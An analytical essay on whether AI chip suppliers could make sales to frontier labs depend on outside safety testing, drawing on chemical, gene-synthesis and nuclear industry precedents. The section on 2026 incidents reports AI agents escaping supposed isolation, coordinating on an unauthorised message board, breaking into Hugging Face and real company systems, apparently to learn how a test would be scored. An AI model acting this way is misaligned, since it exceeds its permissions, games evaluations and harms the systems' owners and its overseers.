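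The seller eventually paid an export penalty, but only after 32 months, and in the meantime Western Digital and Toshiba lost Huawei's business. A chip supplier that refused an American lab over safety would be worse off than they were. If AMD legally sold to a lab that Nvidia had refused, it would face no export penalty and could keep both the profit and the customer.

### When can a supplier act alone?

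Refusing a buyer can still pay if the supplier can sell the chips to others and the buyer can't easily replace them. The supplier gains from refusing if

B(1 − r) > P(1 − f)

where B is the backlash the supplier would suffer if the buyer got all its chips, r is the share of the chips the buyer can get elsewhere, P is the profit on the order, and f, as before, is the share of the chips reallocated. The formula assumes that the backlash shrinks in proportion to the chips the buyer goes without.

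If the sale would bring a profit of 10 and the backlash would cost 6, a supplier that can reallocate 90% of the chips earns more by refusing unless the buyer can replace more than 83% of them. If the supplier can reallocate only half, it earns more by refusing only if the buyer can replace less than 17%. If it can't reallocate any, it never earns more by refusing.

A chip shortage helps the only supplier that screens its buyers, because it has other customers waiting and its rivals have few spare chips to sell to a buyer it refuses. But rivals can divert supply from their existing customers, as Seagate did with disk drives, and they would be most willing to do this for a large lab they hoped to keep as a customer.

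A supplier is thus best placed to screen its buyers alone if it dominates the market, its capacity is sold out, and buyers have only weak substitutes. The market shares in the table are for the last quarter of 2025.

| | Dominant? | Sold out? | Weak substitutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes, with about 65% of AI computing power shipped | Yes | For most buyers, but not for Google or Amazon |
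| AMD | No, with about 5% | Probably, while the shortage lasts | No, since most buyers can use Nvidia's chips |
| Google | No, with about 22%, mostly for its own use | Probably, and it can use spare chips itself | Only for buyers whose software depends on TPUs |

AMD is in the weakest position to screen alone. While Nvidia is sold out, a lab that AMD refused might have to wait for other chips. But a lab as large as OpenAI could probably persuade Nvidia to supply it anyway, and AMD might never win back its business.

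Google is unusual because it can use any TPUs it doesn't sell. If it refused to supply Anthropic, for instance, it could give the chips to Google DeepMind or its other cloud customers, so it would rarely have unsold stock even in a slump. Anthropic would need time to replace the TPUs because it would have to adapt its software and find enough chips from Nvidia or Amazon. But the two companies compete, so Anthropic could reasonably suspect that a safety condition was meant to slow it down. The condition would be more credible if an independent tester decided whether Anthropic had met it and Google DeepMind had to pass the same tests.

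Nvidia comes closest to meeting all three tests. AMD's data-centre revenue, which includes ordinary processors, was $8.5 billion in its third quarter, so AMD couldn't quickly replace a $10 billion Nvidia order without letting down many of its own customers. A neocloud has even fewer alternatives, because it can't design its own chips and its customers often want Nvidia's.

Nvidia would find it harder to refuse OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are designing their own chips and AMD is expanding quickly. While the chip shortage lasts, Nvidia could probably still require them to accept outside testing, but a strict limit on training would give them a much stronger reason to switch to other chips.

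## Could a shared supplier code make screening affordable?

A *supplier code* is a set of rules for buyers that competing suppliers all agree to apply. If Nvidia, AMD and Google all refused to supply a lab that rejected outside testing, the lab would struggle to find enough chips elsewhere, and none of the three would lose the lab's business to the other two.

### Who would have to join

Suppose an American lab wants chips equal to 500,000 H100s in one quarter, and suppliers outside the code could divert 25% of their output to the lab. The table uses shipments from the last quarter of 2025 and leaves Huawei out of the alternatives because the lab could hardly use its chips. As in the earlier example, the order would bring a profit of 10, and the backlash would cost the supplier 6 if the lab got all its chips.

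| Members of the code | Share of AI computing power shipped | Share of the order the lab could get elsewhere | Share of the chips a member must resell for refusal to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia alone | 66% | 71% | 83% |
| Nvidia and AMD | 71% | 60% | 76% |
| Nvidia, AMD and Google | 92% | 11% | 47% |
| Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | 97% | 0% | 40% |

If Nvidia acts alone, it has to resell 83% of the chips it refuses to sell to a buyer, which it can probably do only in a shortage. If Google and AMD join the code, Nvidia has to resell less than half. Google's membership matters far more than AMD's because Google ships about four times as much computing power. However, Google would have to take some chips from its own data centres to supply a rival lab.

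Even a code that covers every alternative doesn't make refusal free, since a member would still have to resell 40% of the chips.

The code would also have to bind cloud companies, because a lab that was refused chips could otherwise rent them. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) reports that rented chips were getting cheaper in Asia in late 2026, after the United States closed smuggling routes to China. Cloud companies there that had lost Chinese customers might have welcomed an American lab.

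### What the members would have to agree

Suppliers that join the code need a common test, since otherwise a lab would apply to whichever supplier had the easiest one. A common test is also cheaper. If four suppliers each paid $2 million to assess each of 20 labs, they would spend $160 million. Sharing one assessment of each lab would reduce the total to $40 million.

The suppliers also need a shared list of refusals. Otherwise, a lab that Nvidia had turned away could place the same order with AMD and not mention the refusal. The list need only show which labs lack approval, not the reasons, which might reveal trade secrets.

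Members would have to trust each other to obey the code, which is difficult when chip contracts are confidential. An outside auditor could solve this by comparing every member's large shipments with the list and reporting only the breaches.

Finally, a member that cheats must expect to lose more than it gains. Suppose AMD secretly sells $2 billion of chips to a refused lab at a 50% gross margin. In a shortage, it could have sold 90% of those chips to someone else, so cheating adds only $100 million to its gross profit. If the auditor catches half of all such sales, any penalty above $200 million would make cheating unprofitable. In a slump, when nobody else wants the chips, AMD would gain $1 billion by cheating, and the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion.

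AMD might leave the code rather than pay a penalty of that size. Members could therefore put down deposits when they join and forfeit them if they cheat, or TSMC could move some of a cheating member's factory capacity to other customers. Expulsion alone would be a weak threat, because an expelled supplier could sell to every lab that the other members refused. Expulsion would matter more if the US government gave members a benefit such as faster export licences.

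### A sample clause

A clause for AI chips might read:

> A member will not supply more than 50,000 H100-equivalents in any twelve months for use by any one developer of frontier models unless that developer holds a current certificate from the testing office. A member that sells through a server maker or cloud company will put the same condition in its contract with that company.

Suppose a lab wants 200,000 H100-equivalents through a neocloud.

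1. **Application.** The lab applies to the testing office, which the members fund but don't run. It describes its models and names the data centres it will use.
2. **Test.** The office chooses an independent tester, so the lab can't look for a lenient one. The tester has 45 days to check the lab's strongest model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It also examines the lab's security and its record of incidents.
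3. **Decision.** The lab passes, fails, or passes on condition that it fixes certain problems. In the last case it gets half the chips at once and the rest when the tester confirms the repairs.
4. **Refusal.** If the lab fails, the office sends it written reasons, but tells the members only that it has no certificate. They stop deliveries above the threshold. The lab keeps the chips it already has, and its supplier holds its place in the queue for 90 days.
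5. **Appeal.** The lab has 30 days to appeal to three people with no financial tie to any lab or supplier. They can order a second test by a different tester, and must decide within another 30 days.
6. **Reapplication.** A lab that loses its appeal can apply again once it has fixed the problems.

If the supplier holds the lab's place in the queue, a mistaken refusal does much less damage, because a lab that wins its appeal loses at most two months instead of going to the back of the queue. Holding the place costs the supplier little in a shortage, because it can sell that quarter's chips to the next customer and give the lab some of the following quarter's.

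The main weakness of the clause is that the tester examines an existing model, whereas the lab wants the new chips to train a more powerful one. Certificates would therefore have to expire after a year or so, and suppliers would have to deliver large orders in instalments. A lab that failed its second test would then lose the remaining deliveries, though it could keep using the chips it had already received.

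### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's main trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after the Bhopal disaster. Members promised to reduce pollution, prevent accidents and look after their products once they had sold them. One part of the code resembled the clause above. If a customer handled a chemical badly, the member was to help it improve and, if that failed, consider ending sales. Each member decided for itself whether to end them.

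King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members' environmental performance improved more slowly than that of non-members. They used US government records of toxic releases from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each release by the chemical's toxicity, and compared each company's releases with the level expected for its size and line of business.

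The study's explanation is weak enforcement. In those years the association did not require outside audits and had not expelled anyone for breaking the code. A heavy polluter could therefore join and benefit from the code's reputation while changing very little, and heavier polluters were more likely to join.

That last finding also complicates the comparison, because companies that chose to join may have differed from the others in ways the data don't capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and got a worse result, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

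However, the same two economists found in a companion study that Responsible Care had reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or by more than two thirds. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, an AI chip code without penalties would work best against dangers that cost suppliers money directly, such as smuggling, and worst against harm that a lab does to the public.

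These studies measured pollution and accidents at the members' own plants, not how often members cut off careless customers. Members probably had even less reason to keep their promise to cut off such customers than to keep their other promises, because refusing a customer loses revenue as well as costing money.

The chemical association later began requiring independent certification. American nuclear operators have long inspected one another through their own institute, which is backed by a government regulator.

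### Gene synthesis companies

Companies that make DNA to order screen their buyers because a customer could use the product to build something dangerous, and a chip supplier might screen for much the same reason. Five of these companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009.

Under a common protocol, members check who the customer is and compare every ordered DNA sequence above a minimum length against a database of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If a sequence matches, an expert reviews it and may ask the customer what the DNA is for. The company then fills or refuses the order and keeps a record for years.

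The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. This self-reported figure excludes the desktop machines with which a laboratory can make its own DNA. Even if the figure is accurate, any company in the other 20% could fill the few small orders that someone would need to build a virus.

Coverage of 80% would be much more useful for AI chips, because a frontier lab needs so many of them. The suppliers outside the code, with a fifth of the market, might be unable to equip a large lab even if they left many other customers' orders unfilled.

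The software check on a DNA order costs very little, and some groups now offer it free, but an expert's time is expensive. Suppose one order in 20 needs an hour of review by an expert at $100 an hour. That averages $5 an order. When DNA cost $1 a base (one letter of the sequence), a gene of 1,000 bases sold for $1,000, and screening would have cost 0.5% of the price. At seven cents a base, closer to recent prices, the gene sells for $70 and screening costs about 7%. These staffing numbers are only illustrative, but they show why members worry that competitors that don't screen can charge less. Those competitors can also promise faster delivery.

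Losing an order costs a chip supplier much more than checking the buyer does. For a DNA company, the main expense of screening is the checking itself, because it refuses so few orders that the lost sales hardly matter.

A voluntary code can also miss a buyer who makes a modest effort to get round it. In a 2024 test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, some of them consortium members. They used simple disguises, such as joining a piece to harmless DNA, and 36 of the companies filled the orders. The result suggests that the members needed outsiders to test their screening. It doesn't prove that a terrorist would have done as well, because the customer looked like a respectable organisation and each piece was harmless by itself.

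Large customers can supply some of the pressure that a voluntary code lacks. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen, which gave those companies an advantage. President Trump ordered a revision of the policy in 2025. A government could similarly support a chip code by renting computing power only from cloud companies that buy their chips from the code's members.

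### The electronics industry's own code

Nvidia, AMD and TSMC already belong to the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry body that electronics companies founded in 2004. Its code sets standards for labour, safety, the environment and business ethics, and members must also ask their direct suppliers to follow it. An approved, independent firm audits a factory, and the factory can show the result to all of its customers instead of being inspected separately for each one.

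A safety condition could use the same kind of shared audit, but the seller would have to pressure the buyer. A company that buys parts can threaten to take its orders elsewhere, so a factory that fails an audit has a strong reason to improve. Under a chip code, Nvidia would have to put similar pressure on its own customers, which would be hard when sales are weak.

Even buyers' pressure on suppliers has had limited results. Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues studied Hewlett-Packard's inspections of its suppliers' factories in *Production Goes Global, Compliance Stays Local* (2015). A factory's country predicted its working conditions better than repeated audits or Hewlett-Packard's importance as a customer did. Local laws and inspectors probably account for much of the difference between countries. By analogy, a supplier code would probably achieve more where the government also checks labs.

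### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a shared code that any AI chip supplier has joined. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they might break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

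In early December the six companies set dates for this work. By 31 December each is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to hold a board committee meeting by then to review its compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the audits have no deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

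None of the reported terms concern chip buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the statement "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A supplier could cite that sentence as a reason not to supervise its customers. Nvidia's own obligations come from its other, growing business of developing models. Martindale reports that Nvidia released a new high-end model in December as part of its Nemotron 4 family.

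Nvidia signed the accord late, but Huang helped bring it about. The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted it after talking to Huang about its principles, and that Huang helped gather support at the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang had also helped shape the text. He was evidently comfortable with outside audits of the labs, and had himself suggested independent evaluators two weeks earlier.

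The accord could also make a safety condition much cheaper to impose. The other five signatories all develop frontier models, and several are among Nvidia's most important customers. If they hire auditors as planned, Nvidia could ask for a summary of the auditor's report before a large delivery. A lab that had already promised the White House an audit would find it awkward to refuse. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and Nvidia could raise the idea at those meetings.

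However, each company chooses its own auditor under the accord, and an audit firm that wants to keep a client may be reluctant to fail it. Under the sample clause, the testing office chooses the auditor. The accord also has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch. The lack of a penalty was also the main weakness of Responsible Care in the 1990s, although the accord's use of outside auditors is an improvement.

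The Next Web reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. They are two of the cloud companies that a chip code would most need.

AMD and TSMC did not sign either, and neither is known to have joined a scheme that sets safety conditions on chip buyers. AMD joined a US government consortium on AI safety testing in 2024, as did Nvidia and more than 200 other organisations, but its members were to help develop tests and guidelines. Nvidia had also signed White House commitments in 2023, which again covered its own models. So the suppliers have repeatedly been willing to discuss how to test AI, but have not offered to make sales depend on the results.

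### Objections to a supplier code

Chinese suppliers would almost certainly stay outside the code. This would matter little for American labs, which have no real prospect of switching to Huawei, but the code would have much less effect on Chinese labs. It could also stop constraining labs in other countries if Huawei began to export in large numbers. The members could review the code if Huawei's share of the AI chip market outside China passed, say, 10%.

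A more serious danger is that the members would write a test that everyone passes, since each of them loses sales when a lab fails. The DNA companies came close to something like this in 2009, when two of them proposed replacing the expert with an automatic check against a fixed list of dangerous sequences, which would have been quicker and cheaper. Other companies and security specialists objected, and the consortium kept the expert. The proposal failed partly because critics could see what the check left out, so the members of a chip code should publish their test and the proportion of labs that fail it. They could also adopt a test written by a government institute, though they would then depend on the government to keep it up to date.

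Google could also abuse a strict test, since it competes with the labs that the code would judge. A large lab could afford such a test more easily than a start-up. A $5 million fee would be 0.05% of a $10 billion order but 5% of a $100 million one, and a small company might spend much of its money during a 45-day wait.

The sample clause deals with most of this by exempting anyone who takes fewer than 50,000 H100-equivalents a year. Testers and appeal judges with no stake in the industry would make it harder for Google to block a rival. But the members would still control the office's budget and could change the threshold later. A company approaching the threshold might reasonably want a vote on those decisions, so the code should give buyers some seats on its board.

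Competition law is also an obstacle. An agreement among rivals to refuse a buyer can be an illegal boycott, so the members would probably have to get government approval or let each supplier decide for itself from the shared test results.

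## Would fear of a backlash after an AI catastrophe favour safer buyers?

Lawsuits over one lab's accident would probably cost Nvidia little. New laws could cost it far more, because they might reduce orders from every lab at once. A far-sighted supplier might therefore prefer careful buyers even if it had no fear of being sued. The argument goes as follows:

1. One lab is careless, and its model causes a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals.
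2. Governments pass laws that restrict every lab, including the careful ones.
3. The labs train fewer models or build fewer data centres, so they order fewer chips.
4. A supplier that foresees this sets safety conditions now, which makes the catastrophe less likely.

### What the threat is worth

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an AI catastrophe leads to laws that reduce Nvidia's value by $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $10 billion a year. A $1 trillion loss would be about a quarter of Nvidia's value on 9 November 2026, when its shares traded at about $174 (Rahman 2026, *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week*).

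Screening could prevent only part of this loss, because a refused lab might rent chips elsewhere and a careful lab can still have an accident. If screening cut the chance by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, it would be worth $1 billion a year. Nvidia's net income in its October quarter was $65.3 billion, or about $1 billion every 33 hours.

The value shrinks further because a model trained on today's chips may not do any harm for years. The table assumes a five-year delay, a 10% discount rate, and an executive who has a 15% chance of leaving each year and cares only about losses that happen before they leave.

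| What the supplier counts | Value of one year's screening |
|---|---|
| The whole expected loss | $10 billion |
| The tenth that screening prevents | $1 billion |
| The same, discounted over five years | $621 million |
| The same, times the executive's 44% chance of still being there | $276 million |

The last row is too pessimistic for Nvidia. Huang has led the company since 1993, apart from his short absence in November. He also owns a large block of its shares, so he would lose money in a later crash even if he had retired.

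To compare this benefit with the cost, suppose a safety condition covers $100 billion of orders a year and leads labs to drop a tenth of them. In a shortage, if Nvidia can sell 90% of the refused chips to other buyers, it loses about $750 million of gross profit. In a slump, if nobody else wants them, it loses $7.5 billion. A benefit of $1 billion would therefore justify the condition in a shortage but not in a slump, and a benefit of $276 million would not justify it in either case.

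These results depend heavily on the 1%, which is a guess. At 5% a year, even the executive in the last row would value screening at almost $1.4 billion and would favour the condition in a shortage.

The $1 trillion figure is probably too high for a temporary backlash. After the November midterms, UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If a pause after an AI accident cut all of Nvidia's data-centre revenue by 30%, the company would lose about $97 billion of gross profit a year at October's rates. The pause would have to last about ten years to cost $1 trillion, although the shares might fall by more if investors had expected fast growth.

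Nvidia could also respond to the threat of new laws by lobbying, which is cheaper than screening buyers. At its 2025 rate, $1 billion would pay for 200 years of lobbying. And if Nvidia's screening did prevent a backlash, AMD would benefit without having refused any buyers.

### Reactor orders and Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is the usual example of one accident ruining an industry. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The plant released little radiation, but American utilities never again ordered reactors in large numbers.

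However, orders had collapsed years earlier. The totals below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Years | Reactors ordered in the US | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |
| 1983–1986 | 0 | 16 |

Orders fell by 90% between the first two periods, before the accident. In the second half of 1974 alone, utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Their finances were getting worse, and they expected to need less electricity. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, published a year after the accident, reported that the cost of building a reactor had more than doubled and that average construction time had risen from about seven years in 1970 to twelve.

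Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, and they therefore warn against blaming it for the industry's decline. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), however, argue in a working paper, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the US fleet.

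The order figures fit Hultman and Koomey's account better. The number of operable reactors kept growing, from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants ordered before the accident. But the accident does seem to have ended some projects. Jersey Central Power & Light, for instance, gave up its Forked River reactor in 1980, when it was 5.6% complete. Power Magazine attributes this to financial difficulties caused by Three Mile Island and to the fear that regulators would refuse a licence or impose expensive rules. Even this project had been in trouble before the accident, since the company had stopped work on it in 1974.

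The immediate loss of new orders was probably small. The CIA's *The Nuclear Reactor Industry* (1983) notes that utilities had cancelled 11 of the 13 reactors they had ordered since 1974. If orders had continued at that rate and the same share had been cancelled, suppliers would have kept only one new order every two years. The accident may also have prevented a recovery in the late 1980s or 1990s, which would be a larger loss, but nobody can measure it.

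### What the reactor suppliers lost

Four American companies supplied reactors: Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering. Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors at Three Mile Island, and a year after the accident it had no new orders. But General Electric, which had nothing to do with the accident, had received none since 1975. Westinghouse was in the best position, with orders for 69 reactors, 24 of them abroad.

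The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described the damage in *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad* (1984). Suppliers had announced enough closures and mergers of factories to cut the country's capacity to supply nuclear plants by two thirds. The CIA expected Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering to leave the business unless they found new orders.

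The surviving suppliers turned to refuelling and servicing the reactors they had already sold. Christensen, Schuller and colleagues, in *Transition to an Operating Reactor Environment* (1986), expected the fuel business to stay stable and profitable until at least 1995. Twenty-two years after the accident, TribLive's *Westinghouse ready for nuclear renaissance* reported that Westinghouse was servicing nearly half of the world's nuclear plants, although it had not built a reactor in the United States for 20 years.

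The accident even created some work for the suppliers, because regulators required changes to existing plants. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate that such changes and other rework could employ 3,000 to 6,000 technical staff a year. But the suppliers realised that the cost of these changes would discourage utilities from ordering new reactors.

A ban on new AI data centres could hurt Nvidia more quickly than a ban on new reactors would hurt a company that sells reactor fuel. A reactor needs new fuel about every 18 months, whereas a chip needs only electricity, which Nvidia doesn't sell. But data centres replace their chips every few years, so Nvidia would keep some of its sales even if nobody built another data centre.

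### Why the operators set up a safety institute

Nuclear companies responded to the danger that one careless firm could ruin the rest. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how the industry set up organisations to coordinate its own reform after the accident. The most important was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which plant operators founded in 1979.

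The institute sends teams of its own staff and other operators' employees to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. It grades the plant and keeps the grade from the public, but the chief executives of the other companies learn which plants are doing badly. A poor grade can also raise an operator's insurance costs. The threat of tougher action by the federal regulator reinforces the institute's pressure on operators.

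Reactor suppliers were in a weaker position to do this than the operators, who held the licences, employed the control-room staff and could change how they worked. The operators also had more to lose, since a second accident could have led the regulator to shut every plant, leaving them with idle assets worth billions of dollars. Most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could tell each other about their mistakes more freely than Westinghouse and General Electric could.

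Suppliers could still have done more. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had written a warning 13 months before the accident, after operators at another plant mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He wanted the company to send its customers clear instructions, but the company sent no new instructions.

In AI, the labs and cloud companies are most like the reactor operators. The nuclear case suggests that fear of a shared backlash can lead such companies to police one another, though the labs compete much harder than the reactor operators did. The case gives little reason to expect their suppliers to take the lead.

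### Chemical shares after Bhopal

Share prices are a more direct measure of how much investors fear a backlash. Two studies looked at other chemical companies after the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's subsidiary in Bhopal.

*Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) compared how chemical companies' shares performed with how the overall market's movement predicted they would. On this measure, Union Carbide was down by about 32% at worst, about two weeks after the leak. Companies that used similar dangerous chemicals were down by 2.7% and other chemical companies by 1.7%. Both groups had recovered completely within 20 trading days, while Union Carbide was still down by about 26%.

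Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, also found a significant fall among the other companies, though it was smaller for those whose earlier financial reports had disclosed more about their environmental record. Investors may have thought these companies were better prepared for new rules. If so, a chip supplier that published how it screened its buyers might lose less after an AI accident.

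A 2.7% fall would have taken about $114 billion off Nvidia's value on 9 November. If better disclosure had halved that fall, shareholders would have been $57 billion better off, but only for a few weeks if the shares recovered as the chemical companies' did. Disclosure is also different from refusing dangerous customers, and the companies that disclosed more may have been safer in other ways.

Neither study measured what happened to Union Carbide's suppliers, which would be the closest comparison to Nvidia. A month of share prices also can't show what later regulation cost.

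### The AI incidents of 2026

No AI accident has yet been on the scale of Bhopal, but several incidents in 2026 could have been much worse. In July, OpenAI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI would score the test.

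Other labs had similar problems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but accidentally connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

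The political response targeted the labs. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times). By 4 December members of Congress had proposed three major bills, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

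| Bill | Main differences | Likely effect on chip orders |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Small |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Some delay if approvals are slow |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside labs and could limit how fast models' abilities grow | Possibly large, if the government used that power |

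The last column is a guess based on the bills' main provisions, none of which sets terms for selling chips. None of the bills had become law.

The incidents had no visible effect on chip sales. Nvidia's revenue grew by 20% in the quarter after the July attack, although customers had placed many of the orders months earlier. Nvidia's board also showed no sign of saving money for a crisis. In September it authorised another $150 billion of share buybacks.

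No large fall in chip shares can be traced directly to the incidents either. The fall on 5 November followed the elections; Gioino put the whole market's loss that day at $3 trillion. Nvidia fell by more than 6% in early trading on 9 November because its board had announced an inquiry into Huang. Any reaction to California's suit cannot be separated from the news about Huang that week. The incidents may have had an indirect effect in September, if they made investors take Amodei's call for a slowdown more seriously.

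No supplier is known to have changed its terms of sale because of the incidents. Nvidia instead released free, open-source security tools on 28 September that isolate AI agents from other systems. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia launches security platform to keep AI agents from going rogue* that the company believes the tools could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Offering this help after a customer's accident also encourages people to keep running agents on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia continued to support OpenAI, and signed the Ohio guarantee the month after the attack.

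The November elections show that a political backlash can hurt chip suppliers badly in a single day, though safety tests on AI models would have done little to prevent a backlash against data centres.

### Would a backlash reduce chip sales?

Even after a catastrophe, new laws might not restrict hardware. A lab that has to wait for approval to release a model can still use its chips for research and safety tests. If the law required constant monitoring of AI agents, labs might need more chips, much as the Three Mile Island accident created work for reactor suppliers.

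Strict laws might also drive small labs out and leave a few large, approved ones that each buy more chips, but this might not help suppliers. In the earlier model of a race, ten labs competing for a $400 billion market spend $360 billion on chips, while four spend $300 billion because they have fewer rivals to keep up with. The market would have to grow by 20% to make up the difference. That could happen if approval made customers trust AI more, but larger buyers could also bargain harder and would be more likely to design their own chips.

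Governments might also buy chips themselves, particularly if they feared falling behind a rival country. France kept building reactors after Three Mile Island because its government wanted to depend less on imported oil. A year after the accident, it had 31 under construction and 22 more in planning, all of them work for its national supplier, Framatome. In the United States, Westinghouse had to wait much longer for government support. In October 2025, 46 years after the accident, the engineering trade magazine ENR reported that the government would help finance $80 billion of Westinghouse reactors. Nvidia earns more than that from data centres in one quarter, so a government would have to spend an enormous amount to replace the company's private customers.

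All three possibilities reduce the loss a supplier should expect, and so weaken its reason to screen buyers. But a frightened government could restrict chips first, because stopping new shipments would take one order to a few companies, while writing rules for models could take months. The Commerce Department already licenses chip exports, and all three bills would put the new AI regulator in the same department. After a catastrophe, a supplier that could show which labs had passed outside tests might persuade officials to let it keep supplying those labs instead of halting all sales.
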